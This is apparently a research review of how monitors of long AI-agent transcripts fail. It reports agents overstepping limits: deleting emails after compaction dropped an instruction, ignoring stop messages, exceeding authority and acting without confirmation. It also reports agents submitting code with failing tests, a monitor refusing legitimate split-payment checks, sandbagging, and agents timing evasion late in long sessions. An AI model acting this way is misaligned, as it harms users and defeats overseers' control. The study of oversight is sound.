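Wen and colleagues found that accuracy improved at every level of critique chains made up only of people. On high school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66.3 per cent for single answers to 82.5 per cent for critiques, 90.6 per cent for critiques of critiques, and 93.8 per cent one level higher. On English reading questions, it rose from 49.1 to 67.2 per cent over the same levels.

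Part of this gain came from the extra effort. A majority vote among separate answers, with about the same total effort as the longest chain, was right 85.9 per cent of the time in mathematics and 57.0 per cent in English. The longest chain scored 8 percentage points higher than the vote in mathematics and 10 points higher in English, a difference of roughly five to seven questions out of 64.

Chains made up only of models mostly failed to improve on the models' first answers. Wen and colleagues took the questions that the models found hard and sorted the results by whether the two texts under review had the right answer. The next table shows how often the critic answered correctly in each case.

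| Texts under review | Gemma 2 9B, first level | Gemma 2 9B, third level | Qwen2.5 14B, first level | Qwen2.5 14B, third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 92.8% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 51.1% | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

When the texts disagreed, the critics were right about half the time, little better than picking one of the two answers at random. When both texts were wrong, the third-level critics almost never gave the right answer, although they could read the question and all the earlier texts. This is partly because questions that both texts get wrong tend to be the hardest. But a critic may also treat agreement between two texts as evidence that they are right.

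When the work is long, operators have a reason to show later critics less than Wen and colleagues did. If a report has 50,000 tokens and a critique of it has 500, a second critic that reads only the critique reads a hundredth as much as one that reads the report, but it cannot find any error that the first critic left out.

Suppose the report contains ten errors, and the first critic lists six of them along with four false complaints. The second critic sees only this list and the passages it quotes, which don't include the other four errors. It rejects three of the false complaints and one of the real errors, leaving five real errors and one false complaint. The list's precision has risen from 60 to 83 per cent, so it looks more trustworthy, but its recall has fallen from 60 to 50 per cent.

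If the first critic finds a share *r* of the errors and each later critic keeps a share *k* of the real ones, recall after *n* levels is

*r* × *k*^(*n* − 1)

With *r* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.9, recall after four levels is 44 per cent. Since *k* cannot exceed 1, later critics cannot raise recall above the first critic's. A second critic that reads the report itself could raise it. If that critic also found 60 per cent of the errors and its misses were unrelated to the first critic's, the two together would find 84 per cent, though two copies of one model would probably find fewer.

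### Telling the critic what to check

A critic has an easier task when it is told which faults to look for. *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (July 2026), a small case study, tested Codex with GPT-5.4 mini on auditing code. The audit had to pass 24 checks. The agent passed them all in 8 of 10 runs with a context of about 11,000 characters, but in only 3 of 10 runs with about 299,000 characters (roughly 75,000 tokens). The result was the same whether or not the added text was relevant to the audit. With so few runs, the drop could be due to chance. On another task, the agent passed every run at both lengths.

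Even in the long contexts, the agent covered more than 92 per cent of the requirements. But small lapses matter when the agent must meet every requirement. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of meeting each of 24 requirements, independently of the others, would meet them all in 79 per cent of runs. At 95 per cent, it would do so in only 29 per cent.

The study also compared a detailed external checklist with a general instruction to self-check. The audit passed in 10 of 10 runs with the checklist and in 5 of 10 with the general instruction. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. However, the comparison is small and covers one model and one kind of audit.

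A self-check can also find an error that the agent then leaves unfixed. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents often ran tests before submitting their work. In at least 43 of 300 failed requests, the agent submitted its work even though its own test output showed a failure that the grader later found too. Software could catch such cases by rejecting any submission with a failed test, without a model having to read the log.

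Checklists and tests cover only the faults that someone thought of in advance. A checklist for the drug report could include comparing every recommendation with the list of excluded patients, which would probably expose the error on page 90. It would not help the critic find a contradiction between two other parts of the report that nobody had thought to compare.

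## What do summaries and divided reading lose?

The main ways to give an overseer less to read at once are to split the transcript, summarise it, let a model search it with code, or have one model extract facts for another to judge. All of them can lose information that a single full reading would have kept.

### Splitting a transcript into chunks

The simplest form of decomposition is to cut the transcript into chunks, have a monitor read each chunk separately, and flag the transcript if any chunk looks harmful. The example session of 500,000 tokens splits into 50 chunks of 10,000 tokens, with 20 actions in each. The monitor reads every token once, so it processes far fewer tokens than if it repeatedly reread the session from the start.

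But 50 readings are also 50 chances to raise a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, the share of harmless transcripts that it flags is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5 per cent

To hold this share to 2 per cent, the limit that Martin and Roger used, the false positive rate per chunk must be

1 − 0.98^(1/50) ≈ 0.04 per cent

or about one chunk in 2,500. The errors may not be fully independent, because chunks from one session resemble each other, so the real requirement is probably a little looser. Operators can't simply accept the extra alarms. As *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, they would overwhelm the more expensive checks that follow.

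Raising the threshold for flagging a chunk also makes the monitor miss more violations. Suppose the monitor gives each chunk a suspicion score, and the scores of harmful and harmless chunks follow bell curves of equal width. If it catches 90 per cent of harmful chunks at a false positive rate of 2 per cent, it catches only about half of them at 0.04 per cent. Splitting would still be worthwhile if a single reading of the whole transcript caught even fewer, as happened in some of Martin and Roger's tests. The single reading could be better if transcript length reduced detection less.

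No threshold helps with a violation spread over several chunks. In the database example, the instruction, the edit and the deletion are in three different chunks. Each chunk deserves a low score, so adding up the scores doesn't reveal the violation either. Two connected events at random places in the session land in the same chunk about one time in 50. For three events, the chance is one in 2,500.

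Overlapping the chunks helps only when the events are close together and a boundary separates them. The operator could also copy the user's instructions into every chunk. If the instructions are 500 tokens long, this adds 25,000 tokens, or 5 per cent. The monitor could then recognise a single action that breaks an earlier rule. But it would still miss the violation in the database example, which also depends on the edit to the settings file.

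### Summaries of summaries

Summaries can bring events from distant parts of a text closer together. In 2021, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short sections, then summarising those summaries until only one was left.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic adapted the idea to monitoring. The company wanted to detect misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. Anthropic can't tell from a single request to click a button on a website whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

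In the first step, a model summarizes each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened as a result. In the second step, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from the same user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, rates the potential harm and cites typical interactions. Human reviewers start with the reports with worrying ratings, then read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

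Examining interactions together can expose a click farm, which reading them separately would not. The system also flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically cover them.

Details disappear in the first step. A 400-token summary of the example session would be shorter than a single action and its result. Sumers and colleagues had people compare summaries with the original interactions and judge their quality. The raters found 96 per cent accurate enough and 98 per cent complete enough. This is good evidence that the summaries describe ordinary use well, but weaker evidence that they capture rare violations. If one interaction in 100 contained a subtle violation and every summary omitted it, 99 per cent of the summaries could still be complete. Violations were probably more common than that in the sample, which included deliberate tests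 by Anthropic's staff, but the published figures don't separate them. A rater could also miss a detail that the summary left out.

### How rules disappear

Summaries are especially likely to drop conditions and exceptions. "Delete the old files, except those the lawyers need" can become "delete the old files", which still reads like a sensible task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue the work. That would explain why prohibitions get lost, since the work can continue without them, though not correctly.

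Researchers examined 44 real coding sessions in which the software had compacted the agent's context and checked which of 269 user instructions survived in the next summary. The summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of instructions about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what not to do or touch.

Losses also accumulate, because each summary builds on the one before. In another experiment, agents received three rules against cheating on a programming task. The models were instructed to keep constraints in their summaries, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the fifteenth 2.4. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. Forgetting the rules did not start the cheating in these runs, because the cheating began before the first summary.

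The best-known case involved Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete but to do nothing until she told it to. Yue wrote in a post, quoted by Willison, that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting emails and continued even after she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

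Compaction may not be the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but thought she might have missed one. Losing an instruction to compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary. The agent deleted emails in 37 per cent of the sessions where the instruction was lost, compared with 8 per cent of those where it survived. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions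 from 30 to 13. It may have failed in those 13 because the summary could still describe the task as deleting emails, as it did in one published session.

In broader tests, Wang and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of such instructions survived compaction on average. In the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, 81 per cent survived. The lower figure comes mostly from small open models, and from conversations into which the researchers had inserted unrelated instructions. The higher figure is probably closer to what users of a leading coding agent experience, but it still means losing about one instruction in five.

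Agents may break rules that a summary leaves out. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never exceeded the limits on their authority after a compaction that preserved those limits, but did so in 87 per cent of cases after one that omitted them. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes deleted rules from rules that remain in a long context but have less and less effect. Larger context windows would reduce deletions by making compaction rarer, but they could make this weakening more common. The paper also describes an attack that causes the summary to omit a legitimate rule.

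An agent can lose its whole task when its context is reset. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an OpenAI report from October 2026 about one such case. After the reset, the agent turned to an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to a message, but it never ran them. Zava recommends that software reload the task and its permissions before the agent can use tools again.

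A monitor can lose the same rules as the agents in these cases. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 monitor, for example, relies on the agent's context. If compaction removes an instruction from that context, the agent could break the instruction as a result, and a monitor with no other source for it couldn't tell.

A separate list of rules would help both the agent and the monitor. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any lasting instructions into a list, which software then attached to each summary. The list captured 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the instructions rose from about 54 per cent, little better than guessing, to between 93 and 96 per cent. This method takes little compute because users write only a small part of most agents' transcripts. But the list would not include the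 edit to the settings file in the database example, because the agent made that change.

### Notes that broaden a permission

A note can also keep an instruction but lose its limits. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents that carry notes from one session to the next. An agent first did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated file, and the user told it to stop asking for confirmation. In a new session, it was given a much higher-stakes task, such as changing a payment. The researchers counted how often it acted without asking the user or running a check that would have revealed a problem.

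Without any memory of the chore, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did this in less than 1 per cent of cases. With the raw transcript of the chore, they did it in 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the model and the set of tasks. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did it in 66 to 81 per cent and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 per cent. In a separate rating of 599 notes, 93 per cent recorded broader permission than the user had given. One recorded that the user did not want to be asked before actions such as deletions.

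Suppose an agent needs to ask first in 5 per cent of its later tasks. The note "don't ask during clean-ups" causes no harm if the agent follows it exactly. But if the note is only "don't ask", the agent gets all of those tasks wrong.

Agents given raw transcripts also acted unsafely far more often than agents with no memory. The advantage of transcripts over notes was largest when the new task involved a single action. When the agent had to carry out a batch of previously reviewed decisions that included a harmful one, transcripts were about as harmful as notes. Operators also can't rely on reading the notes to judge the risk, because the breadth of the notes did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely.

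The experiments tested agents rather than overseers, and the memory came from another session rather than from earlier in the same one. In the test closest to oversight, the models judged other work. After users complained about feedback that had missed errors, Opus 4.7 wrote notes about being more critical. With these notes, it reported flaws in about 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent. A monitor that kept notes between transcripts might similarly keep raising false alarms after one complaint about a missed violation, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

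### Searching the record with code

Instead of replacing the record with a summary, an operator can store it outside the model's context and let the model retrieve what it needs. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. Software stores the text as a variable in a programming session and gives the model only its length, its opening words and instructions for accessing it.
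2. The model writes code to search the text, print parts of it or cut it into pieces.
3. The code can send any number of pieces to helper models, each with a question, and save their answers.
4. The model sees a short extract of the output and writes more code, until it has a final answer.

The next table shows results with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5 mini as the helper. The first three rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the last shows F1.

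| Task and length in tokens | GPT-5 reads directly | GPT-5 with summaries | Code only | Code and helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about program code (23,000 to 4.2 million) | 24.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Research across 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | 0.0 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Combining nearly every line (131,000) | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Comparing nearly every pair of lines (32,000) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

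Direct reading did badly in the first two rows partly because many of the texts didn't fit in GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens. The research questions depend on a few documents, and code alone answered most of them. When nearly every line mattered, code alone did worse than direct reading, and the method beat direct reading only when helpers could read the pieces. Using helpers cost an average of 43 cents a question, compared with 14 cents for direct reading.

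The last row is the most relevant to violations spread over a transcript. Code can place distant lines side by side, which isn't possible when reading in separate chunks. But the example session has 499,500 pairs of actions, and at 1,000 tokens a pair, examining them all would require helpers to read about 500 million tokens. A practical monitor would first have helpers label each action with details such as the database it affects and any setting it changes. A program could then match the deletion of "test" with the edit that changed what "test" meant.

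The model would have to think to look for such changes. In all of these tasks, the question specified what to find, and Zhang and colleagues did not test monitoring.

### Extracting facts before judging them

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested a two-stage monitoring method. One model reads the full transcript and extracts relevant facts into a short ledger. A second model reads only the ledger and judges how suspicious the agent's behaviour was.

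The transcripts came from ShadeArena, a set of tests for monitoring agents. An agent reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes her friends, then pays them. The researchers added harmless email and file searches to make longer versions, which they sorted into six groups, from under 10,000 tokens to more than 50,000. They inserted violations at the beginning, middle or end, and gave each harmful transcript a nearly identical harmless twin. There were four kinds of violation:

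- The agent pays an account whose address closely resembles the right one.
- It pays someone other than the person who holds the role that the user named.
- It splits a prohibited large payment into smaller ones.
- It ignores a restriction on what the money is for.

Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, acted as monitors. They saw the agent's actions and the results but not its private reasoning, and gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The main measure was the suspicion gap:

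average score of harmful transcripts − average score of harmless transcripts

If harmful transcripts average 4.2 and harmless ones 2.0, the gap is 2.2. The gap shrinks if the monitor misses violations or rates every transcript as suspicious.

An ordinary monitor running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the whole transcript with a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour. The gap between its scores for harmful and harmless transcripts shrank as transcripts grew and was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave some sets of harmless transcripts higher average scores than the harmful ones, so the researchers call these monitors paranoid. With the ledger, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even in the group of longest transcripts.

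Long transcripts may also make monitors suspicious of harmless behaviour, which is a second danger besides the missed violations that Martin and Roger measured. But the collapse was clearest for lookalike accounts and split payments. The ordinary monitor did poorly on the other two kinds at every length, so length can't be the main reason it failed there.

Some failures were refusals rather than reading errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all split-payment transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens and 80 to 87 per cent of the longer ones, apparently because it misinterpreted the monitoring task as a request to help with money laundering. The ledger avoided these refusals by presenting the first stage as neutral record-keeping. But the resulting list of small payments was sometimes so neutral that the second model did not recognise it as suspicious.

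The experiment doesn't show that shorter input caused the improvement. Only the second model had less to read, while the first had to find the violation in the full transcript. The first model also had a separate prompt for each kind of violation, which named what to extract. For lookalike accounts, for example, it had to compare the recipient with the user's instruction. For three of the four kinds, it gave a pass or fail verdict, so it had done much of the judging before the second model began.

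The ordinary monitor had no such help, and its prompt included the statement that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious. This statement may have led it to excuse some of the wrong payments.

The scoring rules make the ledger's gap look better too. The second model's guide assigns a score of 1 to a pass and 4 or 5 to a fail. If every fail scores 4 and the first model is right about a share *p* of both harmful and harmless transcripts, the gap is

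3 × (2*p* − 1)

A gap of 1.5 then requires *p* to be only 75 per cent. At that level, a quarter of harmless transcripts would fail, far above the 2 per cent that Martin and Roger allowed.

A fairer test would give the ordinary monitor the same specific questions and give the ledger's first stage only the general instruction. If the ordinary monitor improved as much as the ledger did, the specific questions would explain the gain. Operators could then skip the second stage, but they would still need a question for every kind of violation. If they asked 20 questions separately, the monitor would have to read the transcript 20 times, and false alarms would add up as they do when a transcript is split into chunks.

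*Less Is More for Monitors* describes a related method that passes on the agent's own words. One monitor picks out relevant excerpts and another scores them. With GPT-4.1 mini as the monitor, this raised sabotage detection in a set of programming tasks by 16.8 percentage points, and monitors that read long reasoning gained the most. The second monitor can judge the excerpts independently, but it has no access to what the first one leaves out.

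## Does oversight improve as context capacity grows?

Operators split, summarise and search transcripts because monitors don't read long ones reliably. If models could use more text each year, operators might eventually have the monitor read the whole transcript instead. Whether that would work depends on which kind of capacity grows and how long transcripts are by then.

### Window size, retrieval and recall

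Context window size, retrieval scores such as those on MRCR, and a monitor's recall at a fixed false positive rate are different measures that people often treat as one.

Monitors' recall can be compared fairly only at the same false positive rate. Suppose one monitor catches 80 per cent of violations with a false positive rate of 10 per cent, and another catches 70 per cent with a rate of 2 per cent. If the first monitor's suspicion scores for violations and non-violations follow bell curves of equal width, lowering its false positive rate to 2 per cent would reduce its recall to about 53 per cent, so the second monitor is better at that rate.

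Window size alone is a poor guide to recall. The monitors that Martin and Roger tested all had room for 800,000 tokens of padding, yet their misses increased by anywhere from 2 to 30 times. Retrieval scores may be a better guide. Opus 4.6, which had a high MRCR score, performed fairly well with padding on both sides when it used extended thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a very low MRCR score, could barely tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones above 50,000 tokens in the *Paranoid Monitors* experiments. But these were different tests with different violations, and extended thinking may explain Opus 4.6's result.

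Three models are also too few to establish a trend. There are only six ways to rank three models, so rankings by retrieval score and by recall would match one time in six by chance. Differences in prompts and false positive rates make a match even less informative. A convincing comparison would need a dozen or more monitors, each with the same false positive rate at every length.

Experiments that change one model's training or instructions are more informative, and they suggest that retrieval ability is not enough for oversight. Fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 much better at finding inserted commands but did not significantly improve its detection of the subtler MonitorBench violations. Sonnet 4.5 did much better when its instructions named what to extract, although its retrieval ability was presumably unchanged.

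### Finding a fact and following changes

A monitor often has to work out what was true at a particular moment, such as which database the name "test" referred to when the agent deleted it. This is called state tracking. The answer may not appear anywhere in the transcript, because it depends on a series of changes.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compared state tracking with retrieval in 30 models. In one task, the text describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and then a long series of swaps. The model must say where the balls on one table end up, so only about one swap in 100 matters. In another task, the model reads a program's original files and a series of edits, then writes out a few lines of the final version.

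The next table shows five of the 25 open-weight models. Retrieval is the percentage of correct answers on needle-like tests. State tracking is measured in standard deviations from the average over all models and lengths. The naive strategy is mostly to guess or to assume that nothing has changed.

| Model | Retrieval, 8,000 tokens | Retrieval, 64,000 | State tracking, 8,000 | State tracking, 64,000 |
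|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-Inst | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.31 | −0.35 |
| Kimi-Linear-Inst | 99.2% | 98.9% | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-Base | 95.9% | 98.0% | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 98.2% | 95.3% | 0.97 | −0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.2% | 83.5% | 1.34 | 0.12 |
| Naive strategy | – | – | −0.16 | −0.36 |

Gemma retrieved facts almost perfectly at 64,000 tokens but tracked changes no better than the naive strategy. GPT-OSS had the lowest retrieval score in the table and the best state tracking of the open models at both lengths. Very low retrieval scores still suggested poor state tracking. Qwen3-8B, for example, retrieved only 59.6 per cent of facts at 64,000 tokens and scored −1.12 on state tracking. A high retrieval score may therefore be necessary for good monitoring, but it is weak evidence that a model will monitor well.

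Leading models had the same weakness. At 8,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all scored between 2.04 and 2.07 on state tracking. At 128,000 tokens they scored 1.28, 0.82 and 0.52, a gap that the shorter test did not predict. At 512,000 tokens, the leading models retrieved facts almost perfectly, but on three of the six state-tracking tasks they were often no better than the naive strategy.

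Small errors accumulate in state tracking but not in retrieval. If a model applies each change correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and a single mistake makes the answer wrong, it would be right 37 per cent of the time after 1,000 changes and 14 per cent after 2,000. In a needle test, the model needs to find only one passage, however long the text is.

More reasoning did not solve this. Qwen3.5-35B, which thinks before it answers, did worse than its base version at 64,000 tokens. Thinking models often listed the changes one by one until they had no tokens left to answer, but allowing them more than 16,000 thinking tokens helped little or not at all.

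These results are less worrying for operators than they look, because Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code. Software can replay an agent's edits to a file without error, and a monitor could read the result. Tracking changes this way is harder when they happen outside the files, for example when a user withdraws permission in a message.

### Scattered evidence and long chains of reasoning

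Two transcripts of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, measured three properties besides length that might explain this:

- Scope is the share of the text that the model needs as evidence.
- Dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.
- Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

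In the earlier database example, the evidence is the user's instruction at the start, the edit at action 400 and the deletion at action 900. At 500 tokens each, these make up 0.3 per cent of the session, so the scope is tiny. But the dispersion is about 0.9, because nearly 90 per cent of the other text lies between the instruction and the deletion. The depth is three, because the monitor has to find the edit, infer that the deletion hit the live database, and compare this with what the user allowed.

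Four models answered 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Scope and depth mattered about as much as length, and dispersion (how spread out the evidence was) mattered somewhat less. Length also did more harm when the evidence was spread out. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length among similar questions lowered the predicted score by 2.01 percentage points, compared with 1.13 points when the evidence was close together.

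These effects are small, and Qin and colleagues compared different questions instead of changing one property at a time, so other differences between the questions may partly explain the results. Still, the results suggest that better long-context models will help monitors least with violations like the database deletion.

Long chains of reasoning can defeat models even in short texts. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, gave eight models sets of facts and rules in random order and asked whether a statement followed from them. The longest puzzles needed 22 steps and typically had 62,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the smallest context window among the models. An ordinary program solved the largest puzzles in half a second, but most of the models did no better than guessing once puzzles passed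 ten steps, or about 2,500 tokens. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 67 per cent of the time at 20 steps.

To separate the effect of length from that of depth, the number of steps a question needs, the researchers asked four open models several questions about the same text of about 2,600 tokens. When the models only had to look up a fact, their accuracy was 85.5 per cent, down from 99.1 per cent in a text of 133 tokens. Accuracy in the longer text fell further, to 68.3 per cent, when questions needed ten steps.

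As the puzzles got longer, many of the models increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved, although half of the statements could. Models also often rejected a statement correctly without identifying the missing fact. In the longest puzzles, GPT-5.5 identified it for only 34 of the 84 statements it correctly rejected. A monitor with the same tendency would report no violation in the transcripts that were hardest to follow.

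### Evidence that isn't in the transcript

No amount of reading can reveal evidence that the transcript doesn't contain. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu calculates how much this limits a monitor that reads a single transcript. Suppose an assistant serves many customers, and a fault sometimes makes it give one customer another's address. The monitor sees the request and the reply, and has to block leaks. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean replies it lets through, so guessing scores 50 per cent. It can never exceed

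½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different transcripts with and without leaks look. It is 0 if the two kinds are indistinguishable and 1 if they never look alike.

Suppose 50 per cent of leaked addresses are abroad, compared with 10 per cent of customers' own addresses, and nothing else in the transcripts differs. TV is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the limit is 70 per cent. A monitor that blocks every foreign address reaches this limit, because it stops half of the leaks and lets through 90 per cent of the clean replies. A more capable model with a larger context window could not do better with the same transcripts. If leaked addresses looked just like customers' own, every monitor would score 50 per cent.

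Monitors can also fall far short of the limit. In one test, every leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group where the customer had asked for an address. TV was 1 and a 20-line program made no mistakes, but nine models averaged only 60.9 per cent. When Xu instructed seven of them to check whether the value was the right kind for the request, their average rose from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent. The same instruction made no difference on leaks that looked exactly like clean replies, as the theory predicts.

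The monitor can catch those leaks only if it has something else to compare. Software can rerun the same request with another customer's data on the server. If the answer changes, it must have depended on that customer's data. The next table shows balanced accuracy with and without a rule that told the monitor to compare the two values.

| What the monitor has | No rule | With rule |
|---|---|---|
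| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The transcript and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The transcript and the customer's true record | 68.2% | 100.0% |

Under the rule, a monitor with only one transcript had to imagine the second run. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2 per cent of the time, because models usually repeated the value they had already seen. When models could answer that they were unable to verify a reply, they did so in only 12.6 per cent of the cases that were impossible to decide.

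Checking a reply against a second run also has limits. Comparing just the requested value caught 99.7 per cent of leaks in that value, but only 1.4 per cent of leaks in details the assistant mentioned in passing. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4 per cent of leaks in passing details, but it also blocked 75.7 per cent of clean replies because models word their answers differently each time.

Monitors with a single transcript performed at chance at every session length. The two models that lost up to 39 points in long sessions had a second run and the rule. They fell from near-perfect to barely better than chance, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop. The newest models tested are from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may decline less in long sessions. But having only a single transcript limits any model, and also any debate in which the judge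 and debaters have nothing else.

The same problem could arise with an agent that deliberately does poor work, because a transcript of a mediocre result may look the same whether the agent did its best or held back. Xu suggests comparing runs here too, though the experiments covered only leaks and flattery of the user's opinions.

*Context Scaling* (2026) distinguishes information that is unavailable, distorted, poorly selected or unused when a model makes a decision. A larger window lets an operator cut and summarise less, which reduces distortion and poor selection. Better long-context reasoning leaves less of the text unused. But neither improvement gives a monitor information that is unavailable, such as which server an agent contacted when nobody recorded it.

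### What training for longer windows costs

Training a model on longer texts may weaken it in other ways. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained small models on the same quantity of text from long books, changing only how much of it each model could see at once. Scores on short questions rose until the training window reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell. The researchers suggest that training puts less pressure on a model to memorise a fact when the fact is already in the text it can see.

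Fine-tuning Qwen3 models with documents on the same subject as the questions had a similar effect. The models became better at answering with helpful documents, but worse with no documents or with misleading ones. A monitor that relied more heavily on its context could be easier for an agent to deceive, for example with a false note that the user had approved a change, although the experiments did not involve monitoring.

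The models that Uzunoglu and colleagues trained from scratch had at most 750 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about leading models. Longer-window versions of two larger model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, also scored lower on short tasks than their shorter-window versions, but the versions also differed in other ways. An operator who switches to a monitor with a larger window without testing it on short transcripts may lose some accuracy on them.

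### Transcripts grow too

An overseer that improves every year can still fall behind if agents' transcripts grow faster. The reported transcript lengths come from different kinds of work, so they don't show how fast transcripts are growing. But many coding transcripts already exceed 500,000 tokens, and Qin and colleagues put the context windows of leading models at up to a million tokens.

Whether oversight improves depends on the ratio between the length at which a monitor still works well and the length of the transcripts. Suppose a monitor meets its operator's standard up to 250,000 tokens, half the length of a typical session, and this effective length doubles every year. After two years it is a million tokens. If sessions are still 500,000 tokens long, that is twice the length the monitor needs. If sessions have also doubled each year, they are 2 million tokens long and the monitor still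 covers only half of one. If they have quadrupled each year, they are 8 million tokens long and it covers an eighth.

There are reasons to expect transcripts to get longer as context capacity grows. Martin and Roger note that long transcripts arise naturally as models can complete more complex tasks. The improvements that help a monitor read more also help an agent work for longer, especially when both run on the same model. With compaction, transcripts can grow even when context windows don't.

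A monitor with constant recall would also miss more violations per session as sessions grew. If there is one violation in every 1,000 actions and recall is 60 per cent, the monitor misses an average of 0.4 violations in a session of 1,000 actions and 1.6 in a session of 4,000. The number of misses per action is the same, so oversight is neither better nor worse for a given amount of work, but a longer session is more likely to contain a missed violation.

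Agents could exploit this. Martin and Roger warn that an agent not quite capable enough to evade a monitor in a short session could wait until late in a long one to try. A better monitor would force the agent to wait longer, but that would do little to stop it if sessions had also grown longer.

Larger capacity helps when transcripts stay the same length, and many tasks will not need longer ones. Operators can also limit transcript length by ending each session before it exceeds the length at which the monitor passes its tests, then starting a new one with the user's task and rules. Each transcript would then be short enough to check, but the monitor would need a record of changes that carried over from earlier sessions.
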